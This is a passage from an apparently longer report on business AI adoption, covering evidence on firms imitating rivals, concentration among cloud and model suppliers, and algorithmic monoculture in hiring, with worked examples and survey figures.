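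The spread of chief AI officers, reported in the following year's survey, is a better candidate for imitation. IBM (2026) found that 76% of organisations had one, up from 26% in 2025. Results changed much less. Business Today's *Seven in ten CEOs say AI is already changing their core business* (2026) reports that only 10% of the executives said advanced AI was mainly driving growth, whereas 49% had expected that two years earlier. Companies may have copied the post from each other, since a new job title is easy to copy and easy for outsiders to see, or they may have created it because they had much more AI to manage. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether the companies with the most AI created the post first.

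### What companies tell investors

The Financial Times examined hundreds of filings and transcripts from companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies (summarised in Landymore, *Big Businesses Have a Major Problem With AI*). Over 12 months, 374 of the companies mentioned AI on earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. 87% of those calls were wholly positive about AI, but few companies could explain how it was helping them.

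Landymore writes that the companies' main justification for using AI was that everyone else was using it. The counts can't support this, because they record whether executives mentioned AI and in what tone, not why the company bought it. The only direct support Landymore quotes is the opinion of an analyst at the research firm Gartner. A mention of AI also doesn't show that a company has adopted it. Some of the companies with the clearest gains supplied power or metals for data centres, which they could do without using AI.

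If a company's filings are vague about the benefits of AI, that is only weak evidence that it copied its rivals. A listed company has to disclose serious risks, but it doesn't have to publish how many hours its accounts department saves, and it may prefer to keep that from rivals. Suppose 80% of companies that copied their rivals would be vague about the benefits, along with 60% of companies that had tested AI carefully. If the two kinds of company were equally common, a vague one would have a 57% chance of being a copier, only slightly higher than the 50% chance before anyone read its filings.

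Investors can also influence companies directly. *Feedback on Emerging Corporate Policies* reports that companies raised their planned investment in AI and green technology when the market reacted well to their announcements, and cut it when the market reacted badly. The study attributes this mainly to managers learning from investors, partly because the response was stronger when outsiders knew more about the technology. These companies are relying partly on investors' judgment rather than copying other companies, but if the same investors judge a whole industry, they could push all its firms in the same direction.

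### Hiring the same skills as competitors

Godoy, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Herding Toward AI*, tried to measure imitation from what firms do. They used workforce profiles from the data company Revelio Labs to see which AI skills each firm's employees had, then calculated how closely the firm followed its peers in building those skills. If several banks hire people who can adapt language models, a bank that then does the same would count as following its peers more closely than one that hires specialists in fraud detection.

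The score measures similarity in hiring, which can arise without copying, so the reflection problem applies to skills as well as purchases. If a much better language model comes out, every bank may need people who can work with it. Employees who move between banks take their skills with them, so recruiting from a competitor makes two workforces more alike even if neither bank is watching the other. Some employees may also add "AI" to their profiles just because it has become fashionable.

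Godoy and colleagues also found that firms that followed their peers, by this measure, attracted about $630,000 more capital if they also had *absorptive capacity*, the ability to take in and use outside knowledge.

According to *AI skill herding and capital investment* (Masi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper by largely the same team, the figure applies to a firm that normally raises $1 million a year, has strong scientific and technical staff, and is close to centres of AI research. For a similarly located firm without such staff, following its peers was associated with raising about $510,000 less. These are very large differences for a firm of that size, and causes other than imitation probably account for part of them. For example, a firm that has just raised money can afford to advertise for the same experts as everyone else, so the capital may have come before the hiring.

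The two papers also disagree about employees' profiles. Godoy and colleagues built their measure from them, but Masi and colleagues found that similarity in profiles did not predict investment, while similarity in job advertisements did. If Masi and colleagues are right, investors reward firms for advertising for AI experts, whether or not they have any. This would resemble the earlier finding that companies gained reputation from fashionable technology they had not bought. It would also make job advertisements a poor guide to shared risk, because a firm can advertise for AI experts without depending on any AI system.

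### Adoption where AI is more useful

If firms evaluate AI for themselves, those with more to gain should adopt it first. In *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026) used a Bank of Italy survey from the third quarter of 2024 to study Italian firms with at least 50 employees. They found that larger firms, firms in knowledge-intensive industries and firms with higher labour costs were more likely to use AI.

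Firm size was the strongest predictor of adoption, but the reason is ambiguous. A large firm can spread the cost of a system over more work, and it also has more outsiders watching what it does. Labour costs are more informative, because a system that saves each employee an hour a week is worth four times as much to a firm that pays €60 an hour as to one that pays €15.

Many firms in the survey were also willing to say that AI was not important to their business (33.4%), even though it was almost two years after the release of ChatGPT and they had heard a great deal about AI. Another 11.2% were adopting it, and 28.4% intended to within two years. The rest didn't know or wouldn't answer.

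Ropele and Tagliabracci linked the survey to company accounts and employment records, and found that adoption raised productivity and profitability. They used *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change at adopters with the change at other firms over the same period. If output per worker had grown by 6% at adopters and 2% elsewhere, the estimated effect of AI would be four percentage points. This method removes the effect of permanent differences between firms, but the estimate can still be wrong if, for example, a new manager bought AI and improved the firm in other ways at the same time.

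The adopters also employed more office staff and fewer manual workers, with no detectable change in total employment. AI therefore seems to have changed how these firms worked, so they probably didn't buy it only for show. The gains don't prove that firms tested AI before buying it, since a firm that copied another firm's good decision would benefit too.

Tolbert and Zucker's test for conformity is whether organizations' characteristics stop predicting adoption as a practice spreads. PYMNTS's *Only 7% of EU Companies Considered ‘Intensive’ AI Users* reports that larger euro-area firms were still more likely to use AI in 2025, so size still predicted adoption. This is weak evidence, since it covers one characteristic in two different surveys, but it shows no sign of the shift that Tolbert and Zucker found.

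### How evidence travels inside an organisation

Evaluation requires evidence to reach whoever makes the decision. *How Do Organizations Learn?* (Shaukat, Stegmann and Toma, 2026) reports a field experiment at the World Bank on how staff pass on research about generative AI. The registered plan, *Evidence Transmission*, covered about 6,250 employees in 511 divisions. In three-quarters of the divisions, one randomly chosen employee would read about a study of ChatGPT's effect on productivity. A week later, the researchers would ask that person's colleagues what they knew.

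The researchers varied whether the first reader was senior or junior. They told half the readers that the research came from MIT, had appeared in the journal *Science* and agreed with a second study. They also told half that 75% of a group of colleagues used ChatGPT for work, and told the others that 20% did. Both percentages were genuine, because the researchers had picked two different groups of answers from a small staff survey.

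The research spread further when the first reader was senior. ChatGPT's popularity among colleagues made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that people respond mainly to what others use. The credibility of the research made no detectable difference either, though careful evaluators should have cared about it. The experiment measured how information spread in one organisation, not decisions to buy AI. But if firms work similarly, a decision may depend a good deal on what one senior person happened to read. This would fit the German experiment, where information changed adoption mainly in firms whose respondent had authority over decisions.

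### How many firms use AI

Estimates of AI adoption range from under 10% to almost 90%, mainly because they count different things:

| Survey | Firms | Year | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat | European Union, at least 10 employees | 2024 | Using AI technologies | 13.5% |
| Bank of Italy | Italy, at least 50 employees | 2024 | AI is important and the firm is adopting it | 11.2% |
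| European Central Bank | 12 euro-area countries | 2025 | Any use, including infrequent use | about 70% |
| European Central Bank | The same firms | 2025 | Significant use only | 7% |
| McKinsey | Organisations worldwide | 2025 | Regular use in at least one business function | 88% |

The first two figures appear in Ropele and Tagliabracci's study. The Bank of Italy's question gave cloud computing and robotics as examples of AI, so its low figure may still include firms that most people wouldn't count as using AI. Cyprus Mail reported the central bank's figures. *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations* (Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, 2026) cites McKinsey's figures and adds that most firms are still experimenting.

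Timing explains some of the gap, because AI use grew quickly between 2024 and 2025. The way a survey counts firms can matter just as much. For example, if 10% of 90 small firms and 80% of 10 large firms use AI, only 17% of all the firms use it. But if the large firms employ 80% of the workers, firms that use AI employ 66% of them.

Official statistics appear with a delay, and the central bank's 2026 research describes 2025. According to PYMNTS, nearly half of the firms not using AI in 2025 planned to invest in it in 2026. If all of them did, the share of firms using AI would now be close to 85%.

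For systemic risk, the 7% matters more than the 70%, because occasional users would hardly notice an interruption. Shallow use may also help explain why Lane's *AI and the euro area economy* describes AI's effects on economy-wide productivity as limited and uncertain, even though the Italian adopters had gained.

### Trying AI and keeping it

Imitation may affect who tries AI more than who keeps using it. LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026) reports that the odds of a Microsoft engineer trying a new coding agent rose by 216% if more than a quarter of the engineer's wider group of peers used it. For someone with a 10% chance of trying it, that would raise the chance to 26%. Whether engineers kept using the agent depended on how well it fitted their work. Peers often do similar work, which may explain part of the rise in trying the agent, and firms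 may make these decisions differently from engineers.

Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting and investing in AI*, found that listed and venture-backed companies led the early stages of adoption, while privately owned firms dominated the more advanced stages. Reputational herding would produce something like this, but venture-backed start-ups may also be quick to try AI because it is central to their business. In its survey for the last quarter of 2025, the ECB found that significant use of AI was about equally common across firm sizes and ownership types, but twice as common in young firms. AI's usefulness to start-ups explains this at least as well as copying does.

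Firms sometimes reverse a decision to replace staff with AI. Masi and colleagues recount that the payments company Klarna replaced 700 customer service positions with AI assistants, then rehired people after it saw the quality of the answers fall.

The Italian data on costs and productivity are better evidence of why firms adopt AI than the executives' statements or the tone of earnings calls. The data still can't rule out copying among similar firms, which only the randomised experiments address directly. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell's review of 197 articles links the use of AI to employees' skills, their trust in the technology and the organisation of their work. It is of limited help here because Yalcinkaya and Bidwell assume from the start that organisations are willing to use AI.

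These sources contain little about which suppliers firms choose. In IBM's 2025 survey, however, 66% of the executives said they planned to manage the risks of outsourcing by concentrating on fewer, better partners. This could protect each company from unreliable suppliers, but if most companies judge the same few suppliers to be the best, it would also make them more likely to suffer the same failure.

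## How many suppliers stand behind business AI

Firms that adopt AI may buy different systems, so how far a single failure spreads depends on the number of suppliers and how evenly firms are divided among them. Economists use the term "vendor concentration" when most purchases go to a few suppliers.

A business that buys an AI application, such as a law firm that uses Harvey, depends on the application's vendor, a model developer and a cloud provider. Makers of specialised chips, such as Nvidia, form a fourth layer beneath these. The number of suppliers differs at each layer.

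The effects of a failure also depend on the layer where it happens. If an application vendor goes bankrupt, only its own customers lose their software. If a developer withdraws a model, every application that uses it has to switch or stop. A fault at a cloud provider can stop several models at once. But if a chip maker stops shipping, the chips already in data centres keep working, so the main effect is slower growth.

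### Measuring concentration

The usual measure is the *Herfindahl index*, which is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. If four suppliers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30.

The index would be 1 if a single supplier had the whole market, and close to 0 if thousands of small ones shared it. Dividing 1 by the index gives the *effective number of suppliers*, which is about 3.3 here. This means that this market of four companies is as concentrated as one with 3.3 companies of equal size.

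If all customers are the same size and each has one supplier, the index is also the chance that two customers picked at random have the same supplier. To measure how bad the worst failure would be, you need the largest share rather than the index. In this example, the largest share is 40%.

### Cloud providers and chips

The market researcher Synergy estimated that companies worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon had 26% of this, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Alibaba and Oracle had 4% each, and no other company had more than 3%. These shares give a Herfindahl index of about 0.14, or roughly seven effective suppliers.

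Seven is probably too high. The world total includes several Chinese providers that few American or European firms would consider. For a firm that would choose only among the three largest, the index is 0.35 and the effective number is 2.9. Synergy also counts Anthropic as a cloud supplier with 2% of the market, although Anthropic rents computing power from the three leaders. The figures cover every use of the cloud, so the shares for AI alone could be quite different.

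The three leaders' combined share fell from 62% to 61% in a year. Amazon lost three percentage points and Google gained three, which made the market slightly less concentrated.

Neely (2026), in *Your AI supplier's concentration risk is your risk*, cites a quarterly filing in which Nvidia's three largest direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue in the first half of its financial year. These figures show how much Nvidia depends on a few buyers, but not its share of the chip market, which would be hard to define because Google and Amazon also design chips for their own data centres.

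### Model developers

Payment records are the most useful evidence on who supplies the models. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, can see which AI companies its American customers pay. Its sample covers more than 85,000 businesses and counts a business as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product (Benaich (2026), *AI adoption in 2026*). Ramp's economist reported that 56.8% of the businesses were adopters in October 2026, with 44.8% paying Anthropic, 40.6% paying OpenAI and 6.3% paying SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business (Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

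A business can pay more than one developer, so these figures are not market shares. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid any developer, so at least 28.6% of businesses, or half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both.

In the same figures, 79% of the businesses that paid for AI paid Anthropic and 71% paid OpenAI. If you picked two of these businesses at random, the chance that they shared at least one of the two suppliers would be between 62% and 88%, depending on how many businesses paid both.

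One can calculate a Herfindahl index for models by counting all of a business's payments to any one of the three developers as a single sale. Anthropic then has 49% of the sales, OpenAI 44% and SpaceXAI 7%.

| Market | Largest shares | Herfindahl index | Effective suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, all providers worldwide | 26%, 19%, 16% | 0.14 | 7 |
| Cloud, three largest only | 43%, 31%, 26% | 0.35 | 2.9 |
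| Models, three developers in Ramp's data | 49%, 44%, 7% | 0.44 | 2.3 |

The last row somewhat overstates concentration because it leaves out Google and every other developer. Payment records also omit AI features in software a firm already pays for, and models it downloads and runs itself.

Ramp's customers are not typical either. They lean toward technology, and many large companies use other payment providers, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*. Anthropic's share prospectus provides some of the missing information about large companies. Half of the Fortune 500 pays Anthropic $100,000 a year, according to Fried (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*.

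Most firms that pay for AI spend very little on it. In Ramp's data, the median firm spends $16.32 per employee per month, while the top 1% spend a median of $10,200. Kharazian found that this 1%, largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, accounts for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. If one of the two developers failed, those companies would probably suffer badly and most others would be inconvenienced. But spending is only a rough guide to dependence. A firm may find it harder to do without a cheap model that handles all its refunds than an expensive one that helps with programming.

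### How ten vendors can rest on two models

Suppose ten companies sell invoice-reading software and each has a tenth of the market. The index is 0.10, so there are ten effective suppliers. If six of the products run on model A and four on model B, the index at the model layer is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, which means 1.9 effective suppliers. If the developer withdraws model A, 60% of customers lose their software, even though they bought it from six companies. If both models run in the same cloud, there is only one supplier at the cloud layer.

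This assumes that each product is tied to one model, but many are not. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) describes how Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two popular products for programmers, both let customers choose among models from several developers. The two compete but offer many of the same models.

Using several models can make a product more or less reliable, depending on how it uses them. Suppose models A and B are each unavailable 1% of the time, independently of each other. A product that can do the whole job with either model stops only when both are down, or 0.01% of the time. If it instead needs A for one part of every job and B for another, it stops when either is down, or 1.99% of the time, about twice as often as with one model. Harvey's practice of sending parts of a request to different models therefore makes it more resilient only if another model can take over each part when the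 usual one is down.

A second model is also less help against errors than against interruptions, because models from different developers can make some of the same mistakes.

### Why there are so few developers

Training costs are probably the main reason so few companies supply AI models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and new models, and $2.4 billion on running its models for customers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The research costs the same however many customers use the model. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion, so its research computing took about 60 cents of each dollar. A rival with a tenth of the revenue and the same research bill would spend about six dollars on research for every dollar it earned.

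High costs limit the number of developers, but a company with enough money and computing power can still enter the market. SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's customers, for example, rose by 2.2 percentage points in October alone. A downturn might close the market to newcomers. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a crash unless regulators act first.

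**Differences in quality** concentrate spending too. In October, 69.5% of AI spending in Ramp's data went to the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But quality also leads customers to switch developers. Kharazian attributed OpenAI's summer gains to a good new model, and thought a competing Anthropic model had disappointed because of its price and the rules on storing customers' data. You would expect such switching if many firms compare products for themselves.

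Existing contracts make some suppliers easier to buy from. A firm that already has a contract with Amazon's cloud can add Anthropic's models to the same bill without a new security review or negotiation. Just under half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies. It isn't clear that buying this way leads firms to fewer models, because a cloud marketplace can sell models from several developers. It may do more to keep customers with their cloud provider.

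Bundling AI with office or programming software also gives firms a reason to use their existing vendor's assistant instead of looking for a better one. If the vendor offers only one model, bundling increases concentration among both vendors and models. If it offers several, as GitHub Copilot does, customers may share a vendor without sharing a model. Payment records can't show the size of this effect because the AI isn't priced separately from the rest of the bundle.

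**Copying rivals' choice of supplier** is the cause with the weakest support, all of it indirect. In the experiments on European firms, economists told firms how many rivals used AI but never named a product. Ramp's records show what firms bought but not why. The closest finding is that Microsoft engineers were more likely to try a coding agent if many of their peers used it, but that concerns individuals inside one company.

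The heaviest spenders may be so alike because they copy one another, or because they have similar needs or the same investors advising them.

Anthropic overtook OpenAI, the clear early leader, among Ramp's customers in May 2026, by 41% to 39%. This is some evidence against the simplest version of copying, in which firms buy whatever is most popular, because that should have kept OpenAI in front. Firms may still have copied a few admired companies that switched early, which could speed up such a change.

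### Anthropic's dependence on its clouds and customers

AI developers, in turn, depend on their suppliers and largest customers. Anthropic disclosed its own dependence in a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, and it must pay much of this even if its customers use little. By June 2026 its customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future spending, roughly 2% as much, and many of them can cut their use or leave at short notice. Reports on Anthropic's prospectus give different totals for all its computing commitments, from about $640 billion to $800 billion, apparently because they count leases and other deals differently.

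*'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that an earlier draft of the prospectus listed $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31.4 billion for Microsoft, over seven to ten years. The draft also included about $161 billion of equipment leases tied to the chip company Broadcom.

Google and Amazon are Anthropic's largest suppliers of computing power, own shares in it and resell its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). They also compete with it. Anthropic could therefore lose computing power and sales at the same time in a serious dispute with either one. But both companies would lose money if Anthropic failed, which gives them a reason to keep it running. Their shares may not give them much control, since the prospectus describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held mainly by strategic business partners.

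SpaceX, another large supplier, is less tied to Anthropic. Payments to SpaceX for computing could reach $3.1 billion a month, but Fried notes that either side can cancel the deal with 90 days' notice. SpaceX also owns the AI business now gaining customers fastest.

Anthropic buys from several cloud providers, so if one has a fault, Anthropic may be able to serve its customers from another. This doesn't protect customers against a fault in the model itself, because every cloud runs the same model.

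Anthropic depended somewhat less on its largest customers in 2026. Two customers each accounted for 12% of its revenue in 2025, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10%, and the five largest together accounted for about 25%.

Anthropic has not named the two. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, while others have suggested Meta and Microsoft. The answer matters for shared risk because, if they are application vendors, either one could switch thousands of firms to a different model at once by changing its default. Most of those firms would never have chosen a model at all.

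### How easily firms switch

Market shares that change this quickly suggest that customers aren't locked in. Anthropic took the lead in May, and its revenue then grew by 45% between the second and third quarters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered this growth slow by the company's earlier standards, partly because its models compared badly with OpenAI's.

Easy switching between developers helps businesses after a long failure but does little about a sudden one. If a developer's models stop working when 45% of businesses use them, all of those businesses are affected immediately, even if a different developer led the market six months earlier.

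Using several developers is a better protection, and at least half of the AI-buying businesses in Ramp's data already pay two. But a payment may cover only a few subscriptions. A firm whose programmers use Anthropic's models and whose sales staff use OpenAI's still has no backup if either supplier fails. Neely says the ability to move work between models costs money, requires extra testing and slows teams down. He thinks one supplier is the right choice for work where an interruption does little harm.

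Cheaper models could spread demand across more suppliers. The average price of running a model fell by 21% in one month. Of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, customer service's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian expects such work to favour cheap, fast models. These models already do more work than their share of spending suggests. If they cost a tenth as much per unit of text as the most capable models, the 30.5% of spending that goes to them would buy about 81% of the text. However, OpenAI and Anthropic sell some of these cheaper models, so a firm that switches to one may not change supplier.

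Open-weight models make firms less dependent on the developer, because a firm can run its own copy. The copy keeps working if the developer has an outage or goes out of business. But if the model has a flaw, every firm that downloaded it has the same flaw, and the developer can't correct all the copies at once.

In a recent case of firms moving away from a supplier, The Information reported in October 2026 that Microsoft and Meta, two of Anthropic's biggest customers, were cutting their employees' use of its Claude models (*Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude*). Microsoft had expected to spend about $1 billion a year on Claude for its own staff. It cut this by a third according to Kanchwala's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*, or by more than a third according to 鲍's *Meta、微软设法减少员工对Claude依赖*. At Meta, the number of employees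 using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, fell from about 60,000 to 30,000.

These cuts are smaller than they sound, since a third of $1 billion is about 0.5% of what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Meta still spent more than $105 million on Claude Code in 28 days, or about $1.4 billion a year at that pace. Spending may not fall as much as the number of users, particularly if those who remain use the tool heavily.

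Layoffs explain part of the decline in Claude Code users at Meta, which had dismissed about 10% of its 78,000 employees in the spring. Even if everyone dismissed had used Claude Code, they would account for only about 7,800 of the 30,000 lost users. Most of the rest probably moved to Meta's own tools, one of which had more than 30,000 users by October.

Microsoft was reducing its dependence on Anthropic to save money and have its staff spend more time on Microsoft's own AI tools, while its sales of Claude to outside customers kept growing. Most of those customers have no models of their own to use instead, so when they leave one developer, they will usually go to another of the same few.

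## Employers that screen applicants with the same algorithm

Firms that share a supplier can be worse off even without an outage, a hidden flaw or a change in the economy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that two employers can end up with worse hires when both switch to the same, more accurate algorithm for ranking applicants. They studied *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Later researchers widened the term to include similar algorithms built from the same components.

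### How a better algorithm can leave both employers worse off

Suppose two employers each want to hire one of the same three applicants, one excellent and two ordinary. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant on its list who is still available. Both can buy the same algorithm, which ranks the excellent applicant first, second or third with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Or they can rely on their own staff, who rank that applicant in those places with probabilities 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22. The two firms' staff reviews are independent.

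If both employers use the algorithm, they have the same list and hire the top two people on it. They miss the excellent applicant only when the algorithm ranks that person last, so the probability that one of them hires that person is 0.80.

If both use their own reviews, the firm that hires first succeeds with probability 0.48. If it fails, it has taken an ordinary applicant, and the second firm chooses between the two people left. The second firm's review favours the excellent one with probability 0.63. This is the 0.48 chance of ranking that person first, plus half of the 0.30 chance of ranking them second, because half the time the person above them has already gone. The overall chance is

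0.48 + 0.52 × 0.63 = 0.808.

The difference comes from the second firm. When the first firm follows the algorithm and misses the excellent applicant, the next name on the same list is that applicant 60% of the time (0.30 ÷ 0.50). A fresh review finds that applicant 63% of the time, even though it is less accurate overall.

Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. These are one firm's chances of hiring the excellent applicant:

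| | Rival uses its own review | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own review | 0.404 | 0.398 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 0.419 | 0.400 |

If one firm adopts the algorithm, its chance rises from 0.404 to 0.419 and its rival's falls to 0.398. The rival can then improve its chance slightly by adopting the algorithm too, but this leaves both firms at 0.400, lower than when neither used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess' paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

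The firms aren't imitating each other, since neither needs to know what the other has bought. When a rival adopts the algorithm, the gain from using it shrinks from 1.5 percentage points to a quarter of a point. This makes adoption less attractive, which is the opposite of strategic complementarity. Better information about the algorithm wouldn't prevent the loss, which occurs even if both firms know its accuracy exactly.

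### When the loss appears and disappears

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers any ranking method whose accuracy can rise smoothly toward perfection, with greater accuracy giving a better top choice even after some applicants have gone. It has two further conditions:

1. When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first person on either list is better, on average, than the second person on that list.
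2. The firm that hires second does better, on average, if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own reviews are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose, even though they would make better hires if neither used it.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a firm's own review. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses this algorithm prefers its own review. If the algorithm were nearly perfect, the firm would prefer the algorithm, so at some accuracy in between, it does equally well either way. By the second condition, a firm using its own review would do better if its rival switched from the algorithm to a less accurate review of its own. At that accuracy, therefore, both firms would gain if neither used the algorithm. Making the algorithm very slightly better gives both a definite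 reason to adopt it, but most of the loss remains.

In the example with three applicants, the outcome depends on how much better the algorithm is than the firms' own review. If the algorithm's probabilities were 0.49, 0.30 and 0.21, a firm whose rival used it would keep its own review. With one firm using each method, the chance that somebody hires the excellent applicant is 0.812. Improving the algorithm to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 leads both firms to adopt it, and the chance falls to 0.800. A much better algorithm, with probabilities of 0.55, 0.28 and 0.17, raises the chance to 0.83, which is above the original 0.812.

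Copying could add to the problem when the algorithm's lead is small. If the second firm adopted the 0.49 version just because the first had, the chance would fall from 0.812 to 0.79.

Whether sharing does harm also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under the *Plackett–Luce model*, which builds a ranking by drawing one name at a time and favours better applicants at each draw, the rest of an old list is exactly as good as a new one, so sharing has no effect. Under the *Mallows model*, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of applicants it puts in the wrong order, both conditions always hold. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 applicants in which a firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate independent one.

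The losses they calculated are mostly small. In one example with three applicants, the hires were worth about 4% less when both firms used the algorithm. With three firms and four applicants, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. They also constructed cases in which the total value of the hires turned negative, because some applicants cost more in wages than they produced. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture in that model seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare, but it leaves the question open for other models of algorithmic monoculture. The theorem proves that a loss is possible, but there is little reason yet to think it is large.

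### Larger markets, where some applicants gain

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends the analysis to markets with many employers and applicants, where applicants also have preferences about where they work. In its model, each applicant has a true value that is the same for every firm, but firms see only an estimate with some error. Firms that share an algorithm all see the same estimate, while firms that review applicants independently each get an estimate with its own error.

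Every firm sets a cutoff, which turns out to be the same for all of them, and makes offers to everyone above it. Applicants then take the offer they like best. An applicant gets a job

- with a shared algorithm, if true value + one error > cutoff;
- with independent reviews, if true value + the largest of many errors > a higher cutoff.

In one of Peng and Garg's examples, 1,000 applicants compete for 500 jobs at 25 firms. Applicants' true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an estimate can be up to 0.5 too high or too low. Their formulas imply these chances of getting a job:

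| Applicant's true rank | Shared algorithm | 25 independent reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 20% | 0% |
| 45th percentile | 45% | 0% |
| 55th percentile | 55% | 90% |
| 80th percentile | 80% | over 99.9% |

With the shared algorithm, the average hire is at the 67th percentile. With independent reviews, the average hire is at the 75th, almost exactly the best possible result. Nearly every applicant gets at least one very generous estimate out of 25, and each applicant's highest estimate is too high by about the same amount, so comparing these estimates is almost as good as comparing applicants' true values. Given enough firms, independent reviews beat a shared algorithm even if each review is much less accurate. This result requires extreme errors to be rare, since otherwise one lucky estimate could get a weak applicant hired.

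The effect on applicants is mixed. There are 500 jobs either way, so the number of people without work doesn't change. But an applicant who passes the shared algorithm's cutoff passes it at every firm and can take their favourite job. Someone at the 80th percentile gets their first choice 80% of the time under the shared algorithm and no job the other 20%. With independent reviews, the same person is almost certain to get a job, but gets their first choice only about 34% of the time. A cautious applicant might prefer independent reviews, while weaker applicants have a better chance of work under the shared algorithm.

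When firms review applicants independently, each extra application is another chance of a generous estimate. This favours people who are able to apply widely, and firms may then hire a persistent applicant over a better one who applied to fewer places. A shared algorithm gives every firm the same estimate of an applicant, so applying to more of them gives no advantage.

Real reviews are less independent than the model assumes. Recruiters at different firms read the same résumé and may have the same prejudices, so a shared algorithm probably harms employers less than these figures suggest. But firms often want different things from an employee. A single ranking gives less weight to strengths that only some firms value, and Peng and Garg expect this would make sharing an algorithm more harmful.

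### People whom every employer rejects

Rejection by one of ten employers does an applicant little harm, but rejection by all ten can leave them without work for months. The total harm to applicants therefore depends on whether the employers reject the same people.

Peng and Garg's result weakens the claim that a shared algorithm leaves more people out of work. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) similarly argues that, without evidence, we shouldn't expect separate algorithms to produce much lower unemployment. This seems right if the number of jobs is fixed, but a shared algorithm could still affect who goes without work. A good applicant whom it underrates may get the same low score for every new opening, while independent reviewers would probably correct the mistake eventually.

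Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure how far failures fall on the same people:

homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if failures were independent.

If three systems each fail 10% of people and their failures are independent, all three would fail the same 0.1% of people. If all three actually fail the same 1%, the measure is 10. A value of 1 means that shared failures are no more common than chance would predict. Dividing the observed share by the expected share separates shared failure from the inaccuracy of each system, but even when the value is high, all the systems may fail only a small number of the same people.

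The researchers then tested whether systems built from the same components fail the same people more often. In one set of experiments, they used German credit records and US census data to train models for related tasks, such as predicting whether someone had a job or health insurance. In some runs, all the models learned from the same people's records, while in others each learned from a different random sample.

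Sharing the records usually led to more shared failures. The models' error rates were almost identical either way, so a company that checked only accuracy would not have noticed the increase. The measure was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it was often close to 1. An audit that compares average results by race could therefore miss people whom every system fails.

The results for foundation models were less clear. The researchers adapted CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Contrary to their expectations, models based on CLIP failed on the same people less often than models trained only on the celebrity photographs. They suggested that CLIP's much broader training data had kept the models based on it from learning the quirks of the smaller collection.

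In both image and text experiments, adding a simple classifier to an unchanged foundation model produced more shared failures than retraining the whole model. Two hiring products based on one foundation model could therefore reject quite different people if their vendors adapted it extensively.

These experiments used models that are small by current standards, and a "failure" was a wrong prediction, not a rejection. They also did not test how often models from different developers make the same mistakes.

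### What four million job applications show

The best evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the company's records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. On average, the model recommends 58% of applicants, and employers are very likely to reject the rest without a human looking at them.

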